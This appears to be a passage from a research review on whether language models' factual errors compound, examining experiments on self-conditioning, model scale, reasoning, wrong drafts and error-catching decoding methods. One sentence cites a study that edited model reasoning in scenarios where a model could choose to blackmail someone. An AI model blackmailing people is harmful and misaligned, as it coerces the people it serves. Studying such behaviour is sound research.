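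Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the length of the conversation. In models that answered without reasoning first, accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Adding 7 to a wrong total is no harder than adding it to the right one, so here too the errors seem to have made the models less reliable in general.

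*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) objects that self-conditioning experiments have no environment separate from the written history. In the adding task, for example, a false total in the record is also the number the model must continue from. The objection is weaker for the DNA experiment, where the input sequence stays the same however the researchers edit the output.

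### How far can the two results be reconciled?

| | Zhao and colleagues | Amit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Biographies | DNA sequences |
| Models | GPT-4o | Averages over many models |
| Planted errors | About 0.7 false claims | From a few wrong letters to most of the prefix |
| Location of the errors | The user's message | The model's own answer |
| Can the model check them against the prompt? | No | Yes |
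| Effect on what follows | Close to zero | About 20 points lower after corruption |

The number of errors explains some of the difference. If the slopes from the DNA task applied to biographies, 0.7 extra errors in a five-claim first sentence would lower the precision of everything after it by only about 1.4 points, because the sentence soon becomes a small part of the prefix. Zhao and colleagues could easily have missed a drop that small. But the prefix is still short at the second sentence, where the same slopes predict a drop of about 6 points. Zhao and colleagues measured a drop of half a point there, so the number of errors can't explain all of the difference.

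Logical dependence doesn't explain the size of the effect either, because the effect was large in the DNA task, which has no such dependence, and smaller in biographies, which have some.

A more promising explanation is that the model can recognize errors more easily in the DNA task than in the biographies. The DNA prompt contains both the rule and the input, so an A paired with a C is visibly wrong. A birth date that is off by a year looks like a correct one, and the editing prompt asked for plausible errors. A bad prefix can make a model less reliable only if something about it looks bad, and little looks bad in a biography with one plausible error.

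GPT-4o had also evidently learned that Trivisonno worked in Cleveland, and his name in the prefix was enough for it to recall this. Such knowledge may not protect models in general from earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found only a weak correlation between models' accuracy on reasoning problems with and without earlier errors in the context. These errors could lead even initially confident models into mistakes.

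The difference between the models would be the easiest to remove, because SALT's 55 models, which range from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1, include GPT-4o. Plotting GPT-4o's results on the DNA intervention separately would show whether it is less sensitive to errors than the average model.

### Errors that later text depends on

Neither experiment planted an error on which much of a biography could depend, such as "Agnes Torvald was a Norwegian novelist". Some studies from 2025 and 2026 do make later statements depend on an earlier one, but in chains of reasoning or in dialogue.

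*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) gives a model facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and a question that takes two to six of them to answer. The model writes out each step, and the experimenters alter one step at a time by changing either the text or the model's internal activity while it processes that step. The final answer can follow from the altered step, change in some other way or stay correct. A biography could be scored in the same way. If the planted error calls an architect a novelist, a later claim about a fiction prize follows from the error, the wrong architecture prize is a different kind of mistake, and the right prize means the error had no effect. Zhao and colleagues counted only whether claims were supported, which does not distinguish the first two outcomes.

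*MM-Snowball* (2026) plants errors in conversations about images. In the third turn, the user asks a question that presupposes an object that isn't in the picture, for example why it is running. The fourth turn refers to the object as "it", and the fifth asks for an inference from one of its supposed properties. Because the user keeps mentioning the absent object, a wrong reply may show that the model goes along with the user rather than that it would have continued the error unprompted.

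How researchers plant an error can also change its effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited models' reasoning in scenarios where a model could choose to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, or taken from another model or context, had little effect on the choice, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacement sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The altered sentences in the biographies could therefore understate the harm done by GPT-4o's own errors. But the random letters in the DNA experiment were just as artificial and had a large effect.

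*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to correct planted errors recognized and corrected their own errors far less often than planted ones, even though the planted set included more than 95% of the errors the models made themselves. So a planted error may be easier to recover from than the same error made naturally, at least for models with this training.

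Chakrabarti intervened in long factual prose by changing how the model chose its words after an error, leaving the error itself unchanged. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The reduction doesn't show that the first error caused those claims, because the same change might also have reduced errors after a correct claim.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would plant different kinds of error in the same biographies. For each person, the prompt would ask for the same facts in the same order, such as profession, a prize, the year of a move and the place of death. The researchers would know the right answers in advance and could compare the same claim across versions. The model would then continue from one of five openings, placed in its own answer and not in the user's message:

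| Opening | If errors spread only to claims that depend on them | If a bad prefix makes everything less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The original, all true | No extra errors | No extra errors |
| Reworded, all true | No extra errors | No extra errors |
| Wrong birth date | Wrong ages | Perhaps a few errors anywhere |
| Wrong profession | Wrong prize, correct year of move | Errors in both |
| Several obvious but unrelated errors | Almost no extra errors | The most errors, in all kinds of claims |

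The reworded opening shows whether editing alone has an effect. The last opening tests whether GPT-4o withstood the altered first sentence because the error was hard to notice.

Where possible, researchers should use false openings that the model wrote itself. They could generate many first sentences for each person and keep those that contain an error of the right kind. This would take many attempts for famous people, since only about 3% of the claims in GPT-4o's first sentences were unsupported, but fewer for obscure ones.

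They would also need to establish which later claims depend on the opening. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) does this for reasoning by deleting an earlier sentence, having the model rewrite a later one, and asking a language model how much the later sentence's meaning has changed. A manual review of 200 such comparisons found no mistakes. In a biography, the same test would identify which claims change when the opening is removed, before anyone plants an error.

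Detecting a rise in the error rate of unrelated claims from 8% to 10% would take about 3,200 such claims per version if they were independent. Claims in the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so each version might need five times as many, or about 400 biographies with 40 claims each. At BAFE's price of about seven cents per answer, checking all five versions would cost roughly $134.

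## Do larger and reasoning models compound errors less?

Larger language models make fewer factual errors, but Chakrabarti argues they also "snowball mistakes faster". Much of that trend comes from measuring the increase in errors as a ratio, because a model that is already wrong nearly every time can't get much worse. In an arithmetic task, reasoning before answering kept some models from being affected by their earlier errors, but in other tests reasoning models still followed errors in their context.

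### Eleven models on three benchmarks

Chakrabarti tested eleven open models: six sizes of Qwen3, three of Llama 3 and two of OLMo-3. The Qwen3 models range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (0.6B to 32B), the numbers a model learns in training. None of the eleven models reasoned before answering.

The models wrote biographies of 64 people from the FActScore study, answers to 401 questions from LongFact++, and descriptions of 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, a collection of things real users had asked chatbots about. Claude labelled the claims, using web search for the first two benchmarks and a set of saved web pages for WildHallucinations.

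Chakrabarti fitted the random-intercept model, which gives every answer its own baseline, for each language model and benchmark. Its slope β is the rise, from the first claim to the last, in the log-odds of an error, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of an error. The fit gives error rates at the start and end of an answer of typical difficulty. Chakrabarti reports the starting rate and the relative rise, which is the increase divided by the starting rate. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++. The end rates and the rises in percentage points were calculated from the published figures.

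| Size | Error rate at start | At end | Relative rise | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 14% | 8.8 | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 49% | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 87% | 22.9 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 97% | 20.5 | 0.98 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 82% | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 153% | 17.0 | 1.14 |

The two columns evidently come from the same logistic model, since adding β to the starting log-odds reproduces the published relative rises on both LongFact++ and the biographies. The paper's limitations section, however, describes the starting rates as coming from a separate linear fit, which would make this conversion only approximate.

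### A ratio with a ceiling

The relative rise on LongFact++ is eleven times as large at 32B as at 0.6B. In percentage points, the rise is only about twice as large, and it peaks at 4B. The log-odds also climb steeply up to 4B and then fluctuate, and the 95% intervals for 4B (0.90 to 1.10) and 32B (1.00 to 1.28) overlap.

The paper's 39-fold growth in degradation comes from the biographies, where the share of wrong claims rose by 5.8% in relative terms for the 1.7B model and 229.6% for the 32B model. But the 1.7B model started with 90.1% of its claims wrong, so its relative rise could not have exceeded 11%. The 32B model started at 13.8%, and its relative rise would have been 93% even if its log-odds of error had increased only as much as the 1.7B model's. The starting rates therefore account for a sixteenfold difference, and the 32B model's steeper decline accounts for the remaining factor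 of about 2.5.

In a linear fit in the appendix, the rise in the biographies is 2.7, 7.1, 24.3, 17.7, 15.2 and 22.3 percentage points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, so here too the growth stops at 4B. Larger models also made more claims per biography (7.9 at 32B, 4.5 at 0.6B), so their rise from start to end is measured over more claims. Dividing β by the number of claims leaves no clear trend with size.

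The other results are less consistent. On LongFact++, β rose from 0.54 for the 7B OLMo model to 1.11 for the 32B model, but in the biographies it fell from 1.17 to 0.32. On WildHallucinations, the rise was about 24 points for Qwen3-4B, 37 for 8B, 17 for 14B and 40 for 32B. With only 48 subjects, it is hard to tell whether these differences are a trend or noise.

On LongFact++, the larger models are still no less accurate than the smaller ones at the end of an answer. The 32B model's last claims were wrong 28% of the time, less often than the 1.7B model's first claims. Chakrabarti's abstract opens with "Bigger language models are less reliable," but that is true only if reliability means how much accuracy changes within an answer, regardless of how high or low it is.

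Running out of well-known facts could also make the decline steeper in larger models. A very small model knows so few that it is wrong from the first claim, while a somewhat larger one can get the opening right before it runs out. Chakrabarti tried to rule out missing knowledge by splitting WildHallucinations into subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. The decline was significant for 10 of the 11 models on subjects with a page, but for only 6 on subjects without one. This is roughly what we would expect if models were running out of facts, although smaller samples and higher initial error rates could also have hidden a decline among the obscure subjects.

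### Do errors follow errors more often in larger models?

The relative risk comes closer to measuring compounding than a decline with position does. Chakrabarti calculated it for the four smallest Qwen3 models on LongFact++. In answers with both right and wrong claims, it rose from 1.08 at 0.6B to 1.71 at 8B.

The relative risk has a ceiling too. At 0.6B, 74% of claims were wrong after a correct claim, so the relative risk could not have been higher than 1.35. An odds ratio has no such ceiling. It divides the odds of an error after an error by the odds of an error after a correct claim, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the probability of an error.

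| Size | Wrong after a correct claim | Wrong after an error | Relative risk | Difference in points | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 | 2.4 | 6.2 |

(All columns except the last cover only the mixed answers.)

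The increase remains after the conversion, but nearly all of it occurs between 0.6B and 1.7B. From 1.7B to 8B, the model becomes much more accurate, but the link between neighbouring errors hardly changes. When all answers are pooled, the odds ratio is roughly flat from 0.6B onward.

In the same data, errors cluster more as models get larger but correct claims cluster less, so the choice of ratio affects the conclusion. Across all answers, a claim from the 0.6B model was right 26% of the time after a correct claim and 5% after an error, a ratio of 5.2. At 8B, the figures were 77% and 35%, a ratio of 2.2.

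Restricting the data to mixed answers partly controls for the difficulty of the subject, but it discards 70% of the pairs of neighbouring claims at 0.6B and only 25% at 8B. Most of the pairs discarded at 0.6B must come from answers that are wrong throughout, in which every pair is an error following an error. If answers had eight claims and errors were independent, the odds ratio would be 1 across all answers, but among mixed answers it would be 0.88 at an error rate of 30% and 0.62 at a rate of 85%. The selection may therefore partly explain the low figure for the 0.6B model, and the trend depends on that figure.

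Chakrabarti repeated the measurement on 32 prompts with less-random sampling, to check that the result didn't depend on how the models choose words. This smaller test, which includes the 14B model, also suggests that the increase doesn't continue.

| Sampling | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 1.43 | 2.05 | 2.14 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| Reduced randomness | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.85 | 2.09 | 1.97 |

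These are relative risks in mixed answers, so the ceiling still lowers the smallest model's figures. Even so, the 14B model has a lower relative risk than the 4B model in the first row and a lower one than the 8B model in the second. Chakrabarti describes the result as increasing with scale because the largest model has a higher relative risk than the smallest.

### The share of error due to risk

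Chakrabarti also proposes a reason why larger models might compound errors more. The idea is to compare a model's word probabilities with those of a larger model, which serves as an "oracle". For each token x that the model might write next, let

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_oracle(x)

A positive δ means that the model rates the token as likelier than the oracle does. Averaged over the tokens the model might choose, the square of δ splits into two parts:

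average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part "bias" and the variance "risk". Risk is high when the model agrees with the oracle about some candidate tokens but badly disagrees about others, so the size of the disagreement depends heavily on which token the model samples. Risk grew from 31% of the total in the 1.7B model to 49% in the 14B model, and it is the part that Chakrabarti's decoding intervention reduces.

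The share of risk is also a ratio. Risk and bias both shrink as models grow, and the share of risk increases only because bias shrinks faster. At the start of the first unsupported claim in an answer, the standard deviation of δ was 2.83 for the 0.6B model and 1.51 for the 8B model, measured with Qwen3-14B as the oracle. Some of this drop is expected because larger Qwen3 models resemble the oracle more closely, but the drop doesn't suggest that risk itself gets worse with size.

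### Self-conditioning in larger models

Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of hard subjects by planting errors in a running-total task. Before planting any, they found that larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly. Without reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they compared, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

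The researchers varied the share of errors in the record of earlier turns and found that increasing model size reduces the accuracy lost over many turns, but not the accuracy lost to earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

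Sinha and colleagues go further in one figure caption, writing that self-conditioning increases with model size. That comparison needs the same caution as Chakrabarti's. A small model has already lost much of its accuracy by turn 100 even when its record has no errors, so adding errors can't lower its accuracy as much. The conclusion in their main text, that scaling doesn't remove the effect, is safer.

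Their explanation is that larger models are better at producing the likeliest continuation of their context. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few correct examples in the prompt. If the context contains the model's own wrong answers, it may therefore keep giving wrong answers. This is close to the idea that a model writes more careless sentences when the biography so far looks careless.

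Larger models also weren't consistently more accurate in the image conversations of *MM-Snowball*, where the user introduces the false premise. When the user first asked about an object that wasn't in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly 32.8% of the time at 7B but 14.7% at 32B. In the newer Qwen3-VL, the 32B version did slightly better than the 8B one (57.0% and 51.5%). Two turns later both were below 10%, while GPT-5 was at 49% and Kimi K2.5 at 65%.

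### Reasoning before answering

In the running-total task, reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out preliminary work before each answer. At turn 100, these models were about as accurate when the record of earlier answers was full of wrong answers as when it was correct.

The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the task right, may have weakened its tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. Alternatively, the models may ignore earlier turns. The software deletes the reasoning from those turns, and in the reasoning the researchers read, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

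Other tests favour the second explanation. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason. Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not prevent it, and asking them to check their answers did not remove it completely. If ignoring the earlier turns is what helps, the result may not carry over to biographies. The running-total prompt supplies every number the model needs, so it can do without its earlier answers, but a model writing a biography has to make the second half fit the first.

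Errors can also spread within the reasoning itself. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted errors in written reasoning and let the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3% of cases, explicitly corrected the error in 26.9%, and reached a wrong answer in 27.8%. These figures depend on a language model's classification of the outcomes. When fixed rules were used instead, the share of wrong answers was 43.0%.

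Reasoning doesn't reliably lower the error rate on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced hallucinations in some models, such as Grok-3 mini, and increased them in others. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), Qwen3 models sometimes replaced a correct short answer with a wrong one when they reasoned first. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports higher hallucination rates for reasoning models than for others, but allowing a model to reason more didn't raise its rate further.

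*HalluWorld* (2026) hints that errors might compound when a model has to simulate events. Its "perceptual" questions can be answered directly from the context, while its "causal" questions require the model to work out what would happen next. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated less on perceptual questions (1.7%, down from 3.7%) but more on causal ones (25.2%, up from 20.1%). Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested explanation is that a longer simulation has more intermediate states for the model to invent. Errors would compound if later steps used those invented states, but the published rates don't distinguish compounding from independent errors.

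### Wrong drafts in the context

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that reasoning cures self-conditioning. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong draft solutions and told them to check each draft before writing their own. The table averages the results across four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
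|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% |

Among the open models, size made a large difference for GPT-OSS but almost none for Qwen3. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points and were tested on just 60 problems, so they may have been nearly unaffected.

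The test was easier for the frontier models, though. Three open models wrote the drafts, and Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that those three sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The drafts given to GPT-5 therefore contained a weaker model's mistakes on problems that GPT-5 could usually solve. GPT-5 would presumably have more trouble detecting its own mistakes.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues looked at what the models took from the draft in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and measured how similar two solutions were by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After seeing a wrong draft, the models wrote solutions that were closer to it than those they wrote without a draft, even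 when the prompt said the draft was wrong.

A model can detect an error in a draft and still be influenced by it. In responses where the model itself correctly concluded that the draft was wrong, two Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level.

These drafts are complete failed attempts in the prompt, so they give a reasoning model a whole line of argument to imitate, whereas the artificial answers in the running-total task are single wrong numbers that offer little to imitate. A false passage in a biography is perhaps closer to a draft, since it also suggests what should come next.

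### Citations in three-turn conversations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in longer factual exchanges. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so the tested model answers three times.

Outside programming, the model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge reads the source and counts the claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't fully support the claim, so even a true claim with a wrong citation counts as an error. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged 500 of the 950 conversations for each model, with up to five claims per answer. For programming, they judged whole answers and counted those that used a package or function that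 doesn't exist.

Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rates were 53.8% and 38.2%. Larger models hallucinated less within each family; for example, the rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. All the GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude models in the study are from 2025.

Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate by 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 points for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary models had almost equal rates (76.8% and 75.8%). More reasoning didn't steadily lower the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues note that models cite more sources and make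 more claims when they reason longer, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in the three subjects that require citations and fell in programming. The researchers say it rose because models condition on their own earlier mistakes, and fell in programming because the questions become narrower and easier as the conversation goes on. But the questions change in the other subjects too. In law, the simulated user is told to ask a "specific and focused" question, and specific questions are probably harder when the answer needs a precise source. The simulated user also reads the earlier answers, so if the model invents a court case, the next question may be about that case.

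As more direct evidence, the researchers counted how many wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations.

| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
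| DeepSeek | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek with reasoning | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Repeating a wrong reference is a clear way for an early error to cause a later one, but it is too rare to explain much of the hallucination in later turns. If each repeated reference reappeared once, GPT-5.2 would have repeated about 17 per turn, compared with 166 wrong references in its first answers. Opus 4.5 would have repeated 5 per turn, compared with 256 in its first answers.

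Reasoning was associated with more repetition in GPT-5 and less in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. The shares are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the models repeated correct references. A follow-up question on the same topic often calls for the same paper, so a model that didn't distinguish correct references from wrong ones would repeat some of both. A model that repeated correct references more often than wrong ones would be filtering out some of its errors.

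## Does catching an early error improve the rest of the answer?

If errors compound, repairing one while the model is still writing should prevent others. Suppose the first error in a 20-sentence answer is in sentence 5. In the earlier example, where any error permanently raises the risk of an error in each later sentence from 5% to 15%, the remaining 15 sentences would contain 2.25 errors on average, and repairing sentence 5 would reduce this to about 1.2. If the raised risk lasts for only one sentence, the repair would prevent about 0.1 later errors on average, and if errors are independent, it would prevent none.

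To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of later claims with and without the repair, on the same subjects and at the same length. They would have to exclude the repaired sentence and stop checking after the repair, because otherwise later sentences would improve simply by being checked too. Amit and colleagues came close to this when they corrected letters in a DNA sequence and found that the next letter was right more often. Researchers have designed several ways to catch errors in ordinary prose, mainly to make answers more accurate, but the results below don't isolate the effect on later sentences.

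### Rejecting a sentence before writing the next

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for catching errors during writing, which checks the parts of an answer where the model's confidence is low.

Low confidence is a poor guide to errors in long answers, though. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a model's word probabilities, and the entropy (spread) of those probabilities, could not reliably separate correct from incorrect claims. Spataru and colleagues also found little correlation between such measures and accuracy. Comparing each sentence with freshly written versions of the same biography worked better. Sentences that differed more from those versions tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.41).

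Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, use the model's agreement with itself to check each sentence before it writes the next. They call their method SHARS, for Segment-wise Hallucination Rejection Sampling. A summary on Papernotes, a site about research papers, describes the steps:

1. The model writes a sentence.
2. A detector called HalluSE splits the sentence into claims, notes who or what each claim is about, and writes questions that the claim should answer.
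3. The model answers each question several times, and HalluSE rejects the claim if the answers disagree too much.
4. SHARS keeps the sentence if every claim passes and discards it if none does. If only some pass, a language model rewrites the sentence using those claims alone.
5. The model continues from the accepted text. It stops when it finishes the answer, reaches a length limit or has a set number of sentences in a row discarded.

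HalluSE measures disagreement by semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the model answers "When did Agnes Torvald move to Oslo?" ten times, giving 1971 four times, 1974 four times and 1969 twice. The semantic entropy is about 1.05. If all ten answers are 1971, the entropy is 0 and the claim passes, even though the right year is 1974. The method can therefore catch an error only when the model's answers vary.

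The table shows results for biographies by Qwen3-32B with no length limit. In ordinary writing, the model always chose the most likely word. Self-Endorse, the best of the other methods listed, also checks a model's answers for consistency. One SHARS setting favours more information, and the other favours higher precision.

| Method | Prompts answered | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
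|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, higher precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the gain was 16 to 24 percentage points. SHARS needs roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as ordinary generation. Li and colleagues also tested SHARS on biographies with a 200-word limit and on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers.

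### How much of the gain could come from filtering alone?

The SHARS results listed by Papernotes are averages over whole answers, and none of them separates the benefit to later sentences from the benefit of removing false ones. A filter would raise precision even if errors were independent. If the model writes claims that are 52.4% accurate, and a detector keeps half of the true ones and a fifth of the false ones, the accepted text will have a precision of

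0.524 × 0.5 / (0.524 × 0.5 + 0.476 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

which is almost exactly what SHARS achieved in its first setting. HalluSE is probably good enough to do this. On FactualBio, a set of biographies for testing detectors, it scored an AUROC of 72.9%, the probability that a false claim gets a higher entropy than a true one. If the entropies of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this score can keep half of the true claims while passing only about 19% of the false ones.

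Refusing to answer about difficult subjects also raises precision. In its more precise setting, SHARS left about 17% more prompts unanswered than ordinary writing. If those subjects had the usual number of claims and every claim was false, dropping them would raise the precision of ordinary writing from 52.4% to about 63%, with the other biographies unchanged. In the setting that favours information, the same calculation gives 56%. These are extreme cases, but they show why the comparison should use the same subjects in both groups.

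One design choice in SHARS gives a hint about compounding. After discarding a sentence, SHARS keeps it in the prefix until the model has written the next one, so that the model doesn't repeat the same material. If a false sentence made the next one much less reliable, this should lower precision. But precision was 69.4% with this procedure, compared with 64.8% when SHARS relied on random sampling to get a different sentence. Without rewriting, the order reversed (73.5% with the procedure and 76.2% with random sampling), although SHARS then answered only 54% and 40% of the prompts, respectively. The detector also checked the new sentences in every case, so it could have hidden a harmful effect.

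The results also show that Qwen3-32B often wrote false claims before it had run out of true ones. SHARS produced two more supported claims per biography than ordinary writing, even though the total number of claims fell. SHARS left more prompts unanswered, but dropping difficult subjects can't explain the whole gain. Even if those extra prompts had yielded no supported claims under ordinary writing, its average on the remaining subjects would be only 10.4, still below the SHARS average.

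Running SHARS already produces most of the data needed to test for compounding, because the model makes a first attempt at each later sentence before the detector changes it. Researchers could label those first attempts for accuracy and compare them with sentences at the same position in answers whose earlier errors remain. If correcting the earlier sentences helps, the first attempts should be more accurate.

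### Reducing disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti's intervention, which reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, changes how the model chooses its next words. It reduces the variance of δ, the model's log-probability for a token minus that of the stronger oracle, without changing the mean. To do this, it replaces the model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + ν δ(x))

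where μ is the mean of δ under the model's original probabilities. The squared term makes a token less likely the further its δ is from the mean, in either direction. The program sets λ to reach the chosen variance and ν to keep the mean at μ.

Suppose the model has written "Agnes Torvald won a national prize for" and is choosing among three words. "Her" would lead to the vague but true "her work". The last column shows the probabilities after halving the variance.

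| Next word | Model | Oracle | δ | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| architecture (true) | 30% | 80% | −0.98 | 16% |
| fiction (false) | 60% | 15% | 1.39 | 26% |
| her (vague) | 10% | 5% | 0.69 | 58% |

Chakrabarti kept the mean fixed so that the intervention wouldn't simply give the model the oracle's answer, and "architecture" does become less likely even though the oracle strongly prefers it. However, the probability of the false word also falls, from 60% to 26%, without any change to the preceding text. Such an intervention can therefore prevent an error directly, whether or not errors compound.

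The oracle is also used throughout the answer. Whenever the model underrates the oracle's top-ranked token by an unusually large amount (two standard deviations above the average), the program adjusts the probabilities for two tokens. In answers of about 256 tokens, the program changed the probabilities for 16 to 48 tokens on average, depending on the model.

| Model | Later claims unsupported, ordinary writing | With reduced variance | Relative reduction |
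|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

These reductions are probably overestimates, because Chakrabarti tried twelve combinations of timing and strength and reported the best one for each model. The Qwen3 and OLMo results each come from only about 20 answers. Chakrabarti describes the reductions as the most a program that consults the oracle could achieve, not as results for a method that works without one.

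The direction of the effect is more reliable. When the adjustment began at the token that triggered it, every reduction in variance lowered the rate of unsupported claims in all six models. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, increasing the variance either barely lowered the rate or raised it. For the Llama models, a software limit turned the planned increases into reductions. Both adjustments consult the same oracle, so involving a better model isn't enough by itself to produce the benefit. But this doesn't show that errors compound, since lower variance can prevent errors directly.

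The intervention also doesn't seem to work by shortening the answers. Their length changed by less than 1%, and the number of claims changed by between −9.7% and +4.2%. However, these counts don't measure whether the claims became vaguer, for example by saying that someone won a prize for "her work" instead of for fiction.

### The gap between two false claims

Chakrabarti tried to isolate compounding more directly by reducing the variance only between two consecutive unsupported claims. The first false claim stayed in the text, and the model regenerated the second. Chakrabarti reports that the intervention prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, depending on the model and the intervention's strength.

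The weakness of this test is that it includes only cases where the second claim was originally wrong. The error rate without the intervention is therefore 100%, and any new attempt that is sometimes right will look like an improvement. Chakrabarti used the same random numbers for both versions, so the text would be identical if the probabilities didn't change. But once the intervention changes a word, the model is in effect making a new attempt at the next claim.

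In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, 50% of claims directly after an error were unsupported. At that ordinary error rate, about half of new attempts might be right even if reducing the variance had no effect.

| Model | Expected to be right on a new attempt | Second errors prevented, stronger reduction | Second errors prevented, weaker reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 21% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 50% | 52% |
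| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 33% | 39% |

Only Qwen3-4B did better than expected. The expected figures may be too high, because answers with two errors in a row are probably harder than average. Each result is also based on fewer than 30 claims. A control that randomly changed a few words between the claims would give the right baseline.

Chakrabarti's own measurements also cast some doubt on the proposed mechanism, in which errors spread because the variance of δ stays high after the first one. In Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation was 0.75 just before the first unsupported claim and 1.51 at its first token. It then fell, covering half the drop in 4.4 tokens, and levelled off at 0.82, 9% above where it started. In Qwen3-0.6B it returned to its starting value. Claims in these answers average about 30 tokens, so most of the increase would be gone before the next claim began. The small lasting rise in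 the larger model could still matter, but it may also have occurred because the answer had reached a more difficult passage.

A cleaner test would use the oracle to prevent the first error and then turn the oracle off. Any improvement in the claims after that point would have to come from the changed text.

### Are later errors harder to detect?

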